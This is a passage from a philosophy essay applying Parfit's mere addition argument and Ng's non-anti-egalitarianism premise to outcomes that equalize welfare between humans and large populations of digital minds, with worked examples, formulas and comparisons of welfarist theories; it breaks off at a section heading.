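# Equalizing Welfare between Humans and Digital Minds: The Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Premise

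## The mere addition argument with humans and digital minds

The mere addition argument belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. It begins with a large and very well-off population, adds a second group whose lives are worth living but less good, and then brings everyone to the same level of welfare, between those of the two groups. If the addition does not make things worse and the levelling makes them better, then a larger population of worse-off people is no worse than the smaller, better-off original, which most people find hard to believe. The British philosopher Derek Parfit first published the argument in *Future generations* (1982) and then at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

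Both of Parfit's groups are human. Suppose instead that the first group consists of biological humans and the second of digital minds, computer systems whose welfare matters morally for its own sake. Such minds might come to exist in very large numbers, and levelling could then lower each human's welfare by far more than it raises each digital mind's. Whether the levelled outcome is still better depends on a premise that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng named non-anti-egalitarianism (the equalizing premise, for short). Under this premise, an equal distribution with higher total welfare is better than an unequal one with a lower total, given the same population.

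### Welfare levels and the ranking of outcomes

A welfare level is a number that represents how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and lives above zero are worth living. One can use these numbers without first settling what makes a life go well. Hedonists take welfare to be happiness minus suffering, and Parfit also used a wider phrase, "whatever makes life worth living", for non-hedonists. The numbers are more precise than the facts they represent. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) assumed precise differences in quality of life only for convenience. He thought his arguments required only that some people can be worse off than others, to a greater or lesser degree.

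Total welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare levels, and average welfare is that sum divided by the number of lives. Other things being equal, the best outcome is the one with the highest total on the total principle and the one with the highest average on the average principle. These rankings can differ when the size of the population changes. For example, ten people at level 8 have a total of 80 and an average of 8, and adding ten people at level 2 raises the total to 100 but lowers the average to 5. When two outcomes contain the same number of lives, both principles rank them the same way, because each total is divided by the same number.

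"Better" here means better as an outcome. In Parfit's example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, though no one's wrongdoing caused it. Ranking outcomes is therefore distinct from judging what anyone must or may do, and the two behave differently. Parfit gave this case in *Acts and Outcomes*, his 1996 reply to the philosopher David Boonin-Vail. You can either save a stranger's arm, at great sacrifice to yourself, or do nothing. Saving the arm is the better choice, though you may decline. Now add the option of saving both of the stranger's arms with the same sacrifice. Saving only one becomes wrong, while doing nothing is still permissible, so the order of the two original choices has reversed. Parfit denied that outcomes behave like this. How good A+ is compared with A, he held, cannot depend on whether a third outcome was possible. Unless one believes that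 people should always do whatever has the best results, one can hold that B is a better outcome than A+ even where imposing it would be wrong.

### From A to B

Outcome A contains a large population (ten billion in *Reasons and Persons*) with a very high quality of life. A+ contains the same people at the same level and a second, equally large group whose lives are worth living but less good. Parfit put the two groups on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so neither knows that the other exists. In A, the Americas are empty. Parfit called the second group a mere addition because its members have lives worth living and affect nobody else, and their existence involves no social injustice.

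In the next outcome, which Parfit called Divided B and others write as B−, the ocean still separates the two groups, but both now have the same level of welfare. This level is lower than in A but well above that of the worse-off group in A+. In B, the two halves have joined into a single population. Three judgements connect these outcomes.

1. A+ is not worse than A.
2. B− is better than A+.
3. B is as good as B−.

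To support the first claim, Parfit asked whether it would have been better if the extra people had never lived. He thought few people could honestly answer yes, because the extra people's lives are worth living and their existence is bad for nobody. The third claim is hard to dispute, since contact between the groups changes nobody's welfare level.

The second judgement is the levelling step. In a course handout from Pomona College (2021), A+ has 100 people at 1.0 and 100 at 0.4, and Divided B has all 200 at 0.8. The total rises from 140 to 160 and the average from 0.7 to 0.8. Each better-off person loses 0.2, while each worse-off person gains 0.4. Parfit observed that such a change is an improvement in two ways, because it produces a greater net sum of benefits and reduces inequality. He argued that anyone who denies that the change is an improvement must hold that a loss to the best-off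 matters more than a greater gain to an equally large group of the worst-off. He called this the Elitist View and expected most people to reject it.

The second and third judgements imply that B is better than A+. If B were worse than A, then A+ would also be worse than A, which the first judgement rules out. So B is not worse than A. Yet most people who compare A and B directly believe that B is worse, since everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. The conflict between this belief and the three judgements is the mere addition paradox.

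### Repeating the steps

Some people hold a stronger version of the first judgement, that adding lives worth living makes an outcome better. On this view, B is better than A, and the argument can be repeated. C has twice as many people as B, all worse off, and D is related to C in the same way. The series ends at Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured these lives as painless and drab, containing only "muzak and potatoes". He gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

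The weaker judgement that A+ is not worse than A supports a more limited conclusion, because "not worse than" need not be transitive when things are only roughly comparable. In Parfit's example of a novelist and two poets, neither poet is worse than the novelist and the novelist is not worse than either poet, yet one poet can be better than the other. Similarly, C might be not worse than B, and B not worse than A, even though C is worse than A.

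Parfit found a second argument whose first step is much harder to fault. It starts from an A+ with two very well-off groups and moves to an outcome called Alpha, where both groups are better off, at level 105, and a great many other groups exist at level 45. In the next step, the best-off lose a little and an equally large group at 45 gains far more. This levelling is repeated, each time at a small loss to the best-off, until the series reaches an outcome called Omega. Further rounds of addition and levelling lead down to lives barely worth living. In both arguments levelling makes the best-off worse off, so much depends on the premise behind it. Parfit kept looking for a way to avoid the conclusion, and in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) he still counted it in favour of a principle that it helps to avoid such conclusions.

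### The case with digital minds

The added group could be digital and very large because anyone with suitable hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. They also expected a digital mind to cost much less to keep at a given standard of living than a human does. Their main interest was in minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can, but even minds with that potential could have poor lives. They noted that if hardware owners kept making new minds for as long as it was profitable, wages could fall towards bare machine subsistence, and owners might delete "obsolete" minds and replace them after very short lives.

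In an illustrative example, population A has 10 billion humans at welfare level 80. A+ adds 90 billion digital minds at level 10. In B, all 100 billion are at level 20. These figures do not come from Parfit or from Shulman and Bostrom.

| Outcome | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 80 | none | 800 | 80 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 80 | 90 billion at 10 | 1,700 | 17 |
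| B | 10 billion at 20 | 90 billion at 20 | 2,000 | 20 |

Between A+ and B, each human loses 60 and each digital mind gains 10. Humans lose 600 billion in total and digital minds gain 900 billion, so total welfare rises by 300 billion. Strictly speaking, the last row describes B−, because humans and digital minds remain two kinds of being even if they share a planet and a government, whereas Parfit's two human populations could merge into one. Merging would change nobody's welfare level, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and B can stand for the equal outcome in either form.

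In a second round, adding 900 billion digital minds at level 1 to the population of B brings total welfare to 2,900 billion. Putting all 1,000 billion beings at level 3 then raises it to 3,000 billion. Over the two rounds, the humans' welfare falls from level 80 to level 3.

The argument assumes, without support from this arithmetic, that digital minds have welfare and that a unit of it counts as much as a unit of human welfare. Shulman and Bostrom likewise started from the assumption that a suitably built AI could be conscious and that digital minds could have a moral status at least equal to that of humans. A reader who rejects the argument's assumption will see A+ as only 10 billion humans and some machines, and B as a disaster. A reader could also accept the assumption but doubt that anyone could compare human and digital welfare on one scale.

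### Addition and equalization

Addition compares A with A+, and Equalization compares A+ with B. A person can accept either without the other. Parfit distinguished Same People Cases, in which the same individuals exist in both outcomes, from Same Number Cases, in which equally many but not all the same individuals exist, and Different Number Cases, in which the number of individuals differs. Addition is a Different Number Case, the kind he thought raises the hardest questions. Equalization in the running case is a Same People Case, provided that raising a digital mind's welfare from 10 to 20 improves that mind rather than replacing it with another. Parfit remarked in 1986 that ordinary moral principles apply when the numbers are the same.

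On the average principle, A+ is much worse than A because average welfare drops from 80 to 17, but B is better than A+ because the average rises to 20. So someone may think it a great mistake to create the 90 billion digital minds and still think that, once they exist, the equal outcome, B, is better than A+.

One objection to the original argument seems to show that its steps can't be judged separately. The objector grants that the extra group did no harm when it arrived, but argues that the original group is worse off by the time we reach B, so the addition was bad for them after all. Parfit replied by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century, say the ninth, and never turned into B. We can still ask whether the world would have been better without the extra, worse-off group and, separately, whether a change to B would have been an improvement. Neither question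 is about what the original group suffered because the extra group arrived.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit claimed that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it comes about through mere addition. In 1996 he withdrew the claim that the badness of the inequality in A+ could depend on how it came about. This strengthens the case against mere addition, since the inequality may now count against A+. It does not weaken the judgement that B is better than A+, and if anything supports it.

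### Parfit's further assumptions

When Parfit restated the paradox in 1996, he wrote that we would believe B to be better than A+ "given certain further assumptions". He did not list them there, but his 1984 and 1986 texts leave little doubt about what they were.

Some of the conditions on the levelling step carry over to digital minds by stipulation. Both outcomes contain the same number of individuals. The worse-off are not to blame for their position, which is easy to grant for minds that did not choose their design or circumstances. Nothing else of importance changes. This last condition matters because Parfit was willing to consider that a levelling step might be for the worse if it destroyed, say, the music of Mozart.

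Parfit also supposed that the change from A+ to Divided B happens naturally, perhaps over two centuries, through changes in the environment and without anyone redistributing anything. This keeps questions of injustice and right action out of the comparison. It is an odd supposition for humans and digital minds, who would probably know of each other and whose relative fortunes would depend on somebody's decisions, but the judgement does not seem to need it. In a variant from 1986, the two groups live in one society, the worse-off are deaf, and a cure is possible through which the others would lose less than the deaf would gain. Parfit found it just as hard to deny that the cure would make the outcome better.

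Parfit also made a more fragile assumption, that happiness, quality of life and each person's share of resources rise and fall together. This made Divided B more equal in resources as well as in welfare. If digital minds need far fewer resources than humans, as Shulman and Bostrom expected, equal welfare may require very unequal resources. The judgement would then lose any support it drew from equality of resources.

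Parfit's argument assumes that the two groups are the same size, and this is the assumption that matters most for the running case. Let *n* humans stand at level *h* and *m* digital minds at level *l*, and let *e* be the level at which everyone ends. The total rises when *m*(*e* − *l*) is greater than *n*(*h* − *e*). If *n* equals *m*, the total rises exactly when each gainer gains more than each loser loses, so Parfit could describe the step either as raising the total or as giving each gainer more than each loser loses. With nine digital minds to each human, the two descriptions are no longer equivalent. Any common level above 17 raises the total, but each digital mind gains more than each human loses only if the common level is above 45. At 20, each human loses six times what each digital mind gains. Parfit aimed the charge of elitism at people who put a smaller loss to the best-off before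 a greater gain to as many others, so it does not directly apply to someone who objects to this step.

The non-anti-egalitarianism premise may apply indirectly to the move from A+ to B. That move can be divided into four smaller moves, none of which comes from Parfit. In each of the first three, a better-off group and an equally large group of digital minds at welfare level 10 end up at the same level.

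| Move | Better-off group | Digital minds raised from 10 | New level | Loss to each | Gain to each | New total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion at 80 | 10 billion | 46 | 34 | 36 | 1,720 |
| 2 | 20 billion at 46 | 20 billion | 29 | 17 | 19 | 1,760 |
| 3 | 40 billion at 29 | 40 billion | 20 | 9 | 10 | 1,800 |
| 4 | nobody loses | 20 billion | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |

Each of the first three moves narrowly meets Parfit's condition of equal numbers and a greater gain to the worse-off, and the fourth benefits some without making anyone worse off. The first three leave other digital minds at 10, as levelling in Parfit's second argument left other groups at 45. Anyone who accepts every move and thinks that "better than" is transitive has to accept that B is better than A+. However, the humans' losses of 34, 17 and 9 add up to the same 60 and fall on the same individuals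 each time, while each digital mind gains only 10 overall. A defender of the humans can say that dividing the change into small moves hides what is objectionable about the whole. But that defender must reject one of the moves or deny that "better than" is transitive, a possibility that Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the Mere Addition Paradox*, drew from Parfit's own assumptions.

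## What the equalizing premise says

Parfit's levelling step compares two particular populations. Ng (1989) turned it into a general principle, non-anti-egalitarianism, in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*. The paper responds to Parfit's hope for "Theory X", a theory of population ethics that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and have no other unacceptable consequences. Ng argued that no such theory exists. If adding lives worth living never makes an outcome worse, and if non-anti-egalitarianism is true, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Other philosophers have since reworded the premise in ways that hardly matter for Parfit's two groups of humans, but some of the differences matter a good deal when one group is digital.

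### Three wordings

Ng's formulation compares two outcomes that contain "the same set of individuals". If everyone in one outcome has the same level of utility (that is, welfare), and total utility is higher in that outcome than in the other, then that outcome is better, other things being equal. Hyde (2023) quotes Ng's wording in full in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, dropped the requirement that both populations contain the same individuals. In his version, a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, kept the population the same but relaxed the requirement of perfect equality. In his version, an outcome with a more equal distribution and higher total and average welfare is better "with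 respect to utility".

| Version | Who exists | Distribution in the better outcome | Welfare in the better outcome | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | the same individuals | perfectly equal | higher total | other things being equal |
| Arrhenius | the same number of people | perfectly equal | higher average | populations ranked by welfare alone |
| Huemer | the same population | more equal | higher total and average | better with respect to utility |

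Totals and averages agree when the number of lives is the same, but the other columns make a difference.

The first difference is that Ng's wording covers only redistribution among individuals who exist in both outcomes, while Arrhenius's also covers replacing them with others. Suppose that no humans ever exist and 100 billion digital minds live at 20. Arrhenius's wording ranks this world above A+ in the running case, because welfare is equal, the number of lives is the same and average welfare is higher. Ng's wording does not apply, because the humans exist only in A+. Ng may have intended the broader principle, however. Arrhenius pointed out that Ng's own discussion appeals to cases in which the two populations consist of different individuals.

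Ng's narrower version implies the broader, same-number version if we also assume what economists call anonymity, which says that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which individuals have which welfare levels. Ng's version ranks 10 billion humans and 90 billion digital minds, all at 20, above A+. By anonymity, 100 billion digital minds at 20 are exactly as good as that mixed population, so they are also better than A+. Many people who accept anonymity among humans will object to this step because they think the continued existence of humanity has a value of its own. They can reject the same-number version and keep Ng's.

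The same-number version also would not rank A+ below a population in which somebody killed the existing humans and replaced them with 10 billion more digital minds. Arrhenius compares populations of whole lives, each with a lifetime level of welfare, so the humans would still belong to that population, with shorter and presumably worse lives. It would therefore contain 110 billion individuals and would not be equal.

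Ng's restriction also has a drawback. The obvious way to raise a digital mind's welfare from 10 to 20 might be to alter its software heavily, perhaps so heavily that a different mind results. The two outcomes would then contain different individuals, so Ng's version would not apply, even if every human survived. Covering such upgrades without also covering the replacement of humans would take an intermediate version of the premise, with anonymity among digital minds only. It's not obvious what would justify limiting anonymity in this way.

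### Perfect equality and partial equality

Huemer's wording applies to many more cases than the other two. Suppose that the humans in A+ fall to a welfare level of 40 and the digital minds rise to 15. Total welfare goes up from 1,700 billion to 1,750 billion, and the gap between the groups narrows from 70 to 25. Because welfare is still not perfectly equal, only Huemer's wording ranks this outcome above A+.

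To apply this version, we need a test of when one distribution is more equal than another, and the least controversial is Lorenz dominance. We rank everyone from worst-off to best-off and work out what share of total welfare goes to the bottom 10 per cent, the bottom 20 per cent and so on. One distribution Lorenz-dominates another if this share is at least as large at every point in the ranking and larger at some point. In the example just given, the digital minds are the bottom 90 per cent, and their share of total welfare rises from 53 to 77 per cent, so the new distribution passes the test. A perfectly equal distribution dominates every unequal one.

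Often neither distribution Lorenz-dominates the other. Suppose that the humans fall to 50, half of the digital minds rise to 20, and the other half fall from 10 to 8. The total rises to 1,760 billion. The bottom 90 per cent now have a larger share than in A+, but the bottom 45 per cent have a smaller one (20 per cent of the total instead of 26). The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality on which zero means perfect equality, drops from 0.37 to 0.32. If we measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, Huemer's premise implies that this change is an improvement, even though 45 billion of the worst-off beings become worse off. If we require Lorenz dominance, the premise does not apply. Requiring Lorenz dominance seems much safer, because if one distribution has a higher average than another and also Lorenz-dominates it, its worst-off members must be at least as well off as the other's.

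Shares of total welfare also require more precise numbers. As Arrhenius noted, comparing gains with losses takes at least an interval scale, on which differences between levels are meaningful but the zero point may be arbitrary. Such a scale is enough to make sense of perfect equality and a higher total, but not of shares. If we added 100 to everyone's number, every gain and loss would stay the same, but the shares would move closer together. For Huemer's version, we would therefore need to know where zero lies for a digital mind, as well as how its gains compare with a human's. The move from A+ to B needs only the perfect-equality version, which the rest of the discussion uses, with the same individuals on both sides of the comparison.

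### What the premise holds fixed

Ng's "other things being equal" and Huemer's "with respect to utility" both set aside everything except welfare, but in different ways. Huemer sets aside values such as justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue, and assumes that the worlds are comparable in those respects. Suppose that humans would lose their political freedom if they and digital minds were brought to the same level of welfare. Ng's premise would not apply, because other things would not be equal. Huemer's would still apply, but it would imply only that the equal outcome is better in terms of welfare, and the loss of freedom might outweigh that.

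Parfit questioned what this clause should hold fixed. In correspondence with Arrhenius, he suggested that the premise may be unconvincing if the good things in life are of much worse quality in the equal population. Arrhenius replied that we can assume they are of the same quality in both populations and merely more evenly spread in the equal one. This is easy to imagine for a small drop in welfare, but harder when humans go from 80 to 20, because much of what makes a life as good as 80 may not occur in a life at 20. Anyone who thinks these losses matter more than the 60-point drop indicates has a reason to resist the premise.

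### A derivation from three principles

The perfect-equality version follows from three simpler principles.

1. *Equal division.* For the same individuals and the same total welfare, an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one.
2. *Pareto.* If everyone in a fixed population is better off in one outcome than in another, the first outcome is better.
3. *Transitivity.* If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

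To get from A+ to B, first divide the welfare in A+ equally, and then raise everyone.

| Outcome | Each human | Each digital mind | Total welfare (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 80 | 10 | 1,700 |
| Equal division | 17 | 17 | 1,700 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |

The first principle implies that an outcome where everyone has welfare 17 is at least as good as A+. The second implies that B, where everyone has welfare 20, is better than that outcome. The third then implies that B is better than A+. The same reasoning applies to any unequal distribution and any equal one with a higher total, because the equal level must be above the unequal distribution's average.

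Almost all the controversy is about the first step, which divides the 1,700 billion units in A+ equally. Each human loses 63 units and each digital mind gains 7, so the total doesn't change. The second step gives each of the 100 billion beings, humans included, another 3 units. Someone who accepts Pareto and transitivity but denies that B is better than A+ must therefore deny that the equal division is at least as good as A+. A person who ranks outcomes by total welfare alone will regard the two as equally good, and someone who also cares about equality will prefer the equal division.

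There is little room to defend the premise without relying on a principle as strong as equal division. The premise implies that having everyone at any level above 17, even 17.00001, is better than A+. It would be strange if having everyone at exactly 17 were worse than A+. Equal division implies the premise when combined with the other two principles, and if we rule out such sudden jumps, the premise also implies equal division.

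People who think that nine digital minds to each human are too few to justify the humans' loss could accept a weaker principle. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a condition of Arrhenius's called Inequality Aversion. Under this condition, for any high, middle and low levels of welfare and any population at the high level, there is *some* larger population at the low level for which putting everyone at the middle level is at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal. With levels of 80, 20 and 10, non-anti-egalitarianism favours the equal outcome as soon as there are more than six digital minds to each human, because each human loses 60 and each digital mind gains 10. Inequality Aversion doesn't specify a ratio, so one could accept it and still think that the humans' loss outweighs the gains to nine, or even a thousand, digital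 minds per human.

Anyone who rejects even Inequality Aversion must hold that, for some losses and gains, no number of beneficiaries is enough to outweigh the losses. In the theorem that Eckersley describes, it is the only equalizing condition Arrhenius needs. He reaches the Repugnant Conclusion by adding two other conditions: that an equal population is better than another of the same size if all its members are better off than everyone in the other, and that adding good lives while benefiting everyone else does not make things worse. Disputing the exact rate at which the premise trades human losses for digital gains therefore does not stop the argument from leading to a population whose lives are barely worth living.

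### Huemer's argument

Huemer, one of the few philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, uses the premise to argue for it in just two comparisons.

| World | Original people | Added people | Total welfare (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | none | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 | 99 million at 1 | 200 |
| Z | 1 million at 3 | 99 million at 3 | 300 |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains a little and the extra people have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism. Huemer explains this second comparison in two stages, as in the derivation above. Equalizing welfare in A+ puts everyone at 2, and giving each person one more unit then produces Z. By transitivity, Z is better than A, even though the original people have a welfare of 100 in A and only 3 in Z.

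Huemer calls the first comparison benign addition. It differs from Parfit's mere addition because the original people gain when the others are added. This change answers two objections to mere addition. Some people believe that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and they may not see how Parfit's A+ is better for anybody who exists in A. Parfit himself thought that A+ might be not worse than A without being at least as good. In Huemer's version the original million are all better off, so even someone who gives no weight to the welfare of merely possible people should prefer A+. The added people would also rather live at level 1 than not live at all.

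Benign addition fits digital minds rather well, since people would presumably create most of them to be useful. If the work of the 90 billion digital minds raised every human from 80 to 81, total welfare in A+ would be 1,710 billion and the average 17.1. Putting everyone at 20 would still raise the total to 2,000 billion. The humans' gain makes it harder to object to creating the digital minds, but it barely changes the levelling step.

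Huemer also concludes that, as far as welfare is concerned, all outcomes should be ranked by their totals, because one can construct a suitable A+ whenever the final world has even slightly more total welfare than the first. The premise itself is much weaker, since it applies only when the population is the same and the outcome with the higher total is also more equal.

Huemer defends the premise by arguing that raising total and average welfare presumably makes the world better in one respect, so the premise could be false only if equalizing welfare could make the world worse. The most obvious way it could do so is if equality were bad in itself. But most people think equality is good in itself, and nearly everyone else, including Huemer, thinks it is neutral.

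This puts the burden of proof on opponents of the premise, but they have a reply. Equalizing welfare takes from some individuals and gives to others, and one can object to that without objecting to the resulting pattern. Someone who believes that a loss of 63 to one human matters more than gains of 7 to nine digital minds could still think it excellent if the digital minds rose to 80 without anyone losing welfare, which would also produce perfect equality. That person objects to adding up many small gains until they outweigh a large loss, and Huemer's presumption about totals rests on the assumption that we may do so.

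In a footnote to the same passage, Huemer lists theories by Theodore Sider, Parfit and Stuart Rachels that conflict with the premise. Sider's formula favours the better-off, and Sider rejected it for that reason. Parfit's and Rachels's positions do not depend on the belief that equality is bad. Parfit was concerned with losing the best things in life, and Rachels denies that "better than" is transitive.

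### Claims that the premise does not make

Ng deliberately used a double negative in naming the premise, because it denies only anti-egalitarianism. Anti-egalitarianism here means the view that an outcome with more total welfare, equally shared, can be worse than one with less, unequally shared. The premise doesn't imply that equality has any value, so someone indifferent to equality can accept it because the total is higher.

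The premise also does not favour equality when it lowers total welfare. If everyone in the running case ended at 15, total welfare would be 1,500 billion, less than in A+, so the premise would not apply. It does not apply to a change that raises the total while increasing inequality, such as giving each human another 20 units and leaving the digital minds at 10.

The premise concerns equality of welfare, which may coexist with very unequal resources. How many resources it would take to move anyone from one welfare level to another is a separate question, assumed to be settled before the outcomes are compared.

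The premise only ranks outcomes, so it does not imply that humans must give anything up, that digital minds may demand that they do, or that a government may force them to.

### How low the common level can go

Although the premise doesn't require that anyone make sacrifices, it does rank some very large losses as improvements. How large they can be depends on the number of digital minds to each human. Let humans be at level *u*, digital minds at a lower level *d*, and let there be *r* digital minds to each human. One human and the corresponding *r* digital minds have *u* + *rd* units of welfare between the 1 + *r* of them. Their average is therefore

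(*u* + *rd*) / (1 + *r*) = *d* + (*u* − *d*) / (1 + *r*).

If everyone has the same welfare level and that level is above this number, total welfare is higher than in the unequal outcome, so the equal outcome is better under the premise. This number is therefore the lower bound for the equal level. With *u* at 80 and *d* at 10, the lower bound is as follows:

| Digital minds per human (*r*) | Floor | Loss to each human at the floor | Gain to each digital mind at the floor |
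|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| 9 | 17 | 63 | 7 |
| 99 | 10.7 | 69.3 | 0.7 |
| 999 | 10.07 | 69.93 | 0.07 |

As *r* grows, the floor falls towards *d*, the digital minds' starting level. With 999 digital minds per human, the premise implies that an outcome with everyone at 10.08 is better than A+. In the move from A+ to that outcome, the humans would lose nearly all of their advantage, while each digital mind would gain less than a tenth of a unit.

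Other versions of the argument also depend on the size of the worse-off population, which here is the digital one. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, uses Arrhenius's wording to compare an A+ containing people at 100 and others at 1 with a Z in which everyone is at 2. Nebel specifies only that there are enough people at 1 to bring the average below 2. By the formula, that takes more than 98 of them for each person at 100.

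The floor is the lowest common level that the premise ranks above A+, and higher common levels are better still. If everyone could be brought to 60, that outcome would also be better than A+ under the premise, and better than everyone at 20 by Pareto. Humans need not end up near the floor in an equal outcome just because the digital population is large, but if they did, the outcome would still be better than A+ under the premise.

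### How many digital minds to expect

Nobody knows what *r* will be or whether digital minds will exist. The two most detailed estimates of their scale measure different things.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 73 per cent probability that anyone will ever create such a mind, and a 40 per cent probability that it will happen by 2040.

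Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much welfare capacity as a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. In a world with 10 billion humans, a trillion human equivalents would be 100 per human. If each digital mind had the capacity of one human, the floor in our example would be about 10.7.

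That last "if" is needed because participants estimated welfare capacity, not numbers of minds. Welfare capacity is how much a being can be benefited or harmed, so one mind with a thousand times the capacity of a human would count as a thousand humans. Most participants doubted that such minds would make up much of the total within ten years, which makes it somewhat more reasonable to read the answers as rough numbers of minds. But participants disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. Among those who didn't answer "never", the mean time to reach a trillion human equivalents was almost 500 years. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds likely or important. The addition step of the argument requires the welfare of digital minds to be positive overall, and participants did not agree on whether it would be.

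The other estimate counts individuals. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls a system a digital mind if it has enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to deal with an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. These traits make a system a natural candidate for moral concern, but a system could have all of them and no welfare. Shiller based one set of projections on possible uses of such systems, for example as virtual friends, assistants and employees, and another on the growth of computing power. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95 per cent interval that covers several orders of magnitude.

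On the central estimate for 2050, humans might still outnumber digital minds. With 2 billion digital minds and 10 billion humans, *r* would be 0.2 and the floor a little over 68. Total welfare could then rise with each human losing less than 12 units and each digital mind gaining more than 58. Few people who accept that digital minds have welfare would object to that change. The nine-to-one ratio of the running case is near the top of the range, since the 97.5th percentile of Shiller's use-based projection for 2050 is about 91 billion digital minds. An optimistic projection from computing power, which assumes that a thousandth of that power goes to digital minds, gives 284 billion, or about 28 per human, and a floor of 12.4.

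If the first digital mind arrives in 2040, the survey's medians imply a far larger digital population by 2050 than Shiller's central projections do. This is partly because participants had to assume that a digital mind would be created by 2040, and some reasoned that there would then be enough computing power to run a great many at once. Shiller agrees that computing power is unlikely to be the main constraint, but expects the numbers to depend on what people want digital minds for. Both sets of figures are too uncertain to establish whether the running case is typical, but they show that ratios from well below one to a hundred or more are worth considering. The premise is much easier to accept at the lower end of that range.

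Any such ratio also depends on what counts as one mind. A single model on one cluster of processors might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and Shiller would count a hundred minds. Caviola and Saad found no suitable criterion and let their participants decide. How we divide minds may not matter for total welfare, but it matters a great deal for equal welfare. Suppose that what we took to be 90 billion digital minds at level 10 are really 900 billion smaller ones at level 1. The total in A+ is still 1,700 billion, and nothing in anyone's experience has changed, but the floor on the equal level falls from 17 to less than 2.

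## Total, average and priority-weighted welfare

The derivation of the equalizing premise did not rely on any particular theory of how welfare makes outcomes better. But most people who rank B above A+ will have such a theory, and theories that all rank B above A+ can still differ in how they rank an outcome that leaves humans with almost nothing. The theories compared here are all welfarist: they rank outcomes only by how many individuals have each level of welfare, regardless of whether those individuals are human or digital.

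### Six rankings of the running case

| Theory | What it measures | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | sum of welfare, in billions | 800 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | welfare per life | 80 | 17 | 20 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | sum of welfare minus 15 for each life, in billions | 650 | 200 | 500 |
| Number-dampened utilitarianism | average times the square root of the number of lives in billions | 253 | 170 | 200 |
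| Prioritarianism | sum of the square roots of welfare, in billions | 89 | 374 | 447 |
| Maximin | level of the worst-off | 80 | 10 | 20 |

Each row has its own scale, so only the order within a row matters. B ranks above A+ in every row, but A+ ranks above A only under total utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Under the other four theories, A is the best of the three outcomes.

On the total and average views, B is better only because it contains more welfare, and the even spread of that welfare makes no difference.

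Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before summing, so an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare is above that amount. A+ and B contain the same number of lives, so the total subtracted is the same for both (1,500 billion with a critical level of 15), and B stays 300 billion ahead. With a critical level of 25, both outcomes have negative values, but B is still better, at −500 billion compared with −800 billion for A+.

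This holds only if lives below the critical level count against an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* also mentions a version, due to Gregory Kavka, on which such lives are neutral. If "neutral" means that they add nothing whatever their level, then with a critical level of 25, B has no value and A+ has the value of 10 billion humans at 80, so A+ is better. Someone could defend the humans this way, but the view contradicts the Pareto principle, because it implies that a world of digital minds at 20 is no better than one with the same minds at 10, even if nobody loses anything from the improvement.

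Number-dampened utilitarianism comes from Ng, who called it Theory X′. It multiplies average welfare by a factor that rises with the number of lives, but ever more slowly. The table uses the square root as an illustration, but the factor needs an upper limit to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion altogether. The choice of factor doesn't affect how A+ and B rank against each other, because both contain the same number of lives. Ng presented Theory X′ as meeting all of Parfit's requirements, except that it sometimes counts adding good lives as a change for the worse. He did not adopt it himself, and recommended the total principle for impartial comparisons.

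Some welfarist theories conflict with the equalizing premise. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, set aside Theodore Sider's theory for this reason. Sider's theory implies that for any equal population of two or more people with good lives, some unequal population of the same size with a lower average is better. On this theory, adding a good life never makes things worse, and the Repugnant Conclusion is avoided, so by Ng's result the theory must reject the equalizing premise. A theory that put nearly all its weight on the best-off 10 billion would value A+ at close to 80 and B at 20.

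### Priority to the worse off

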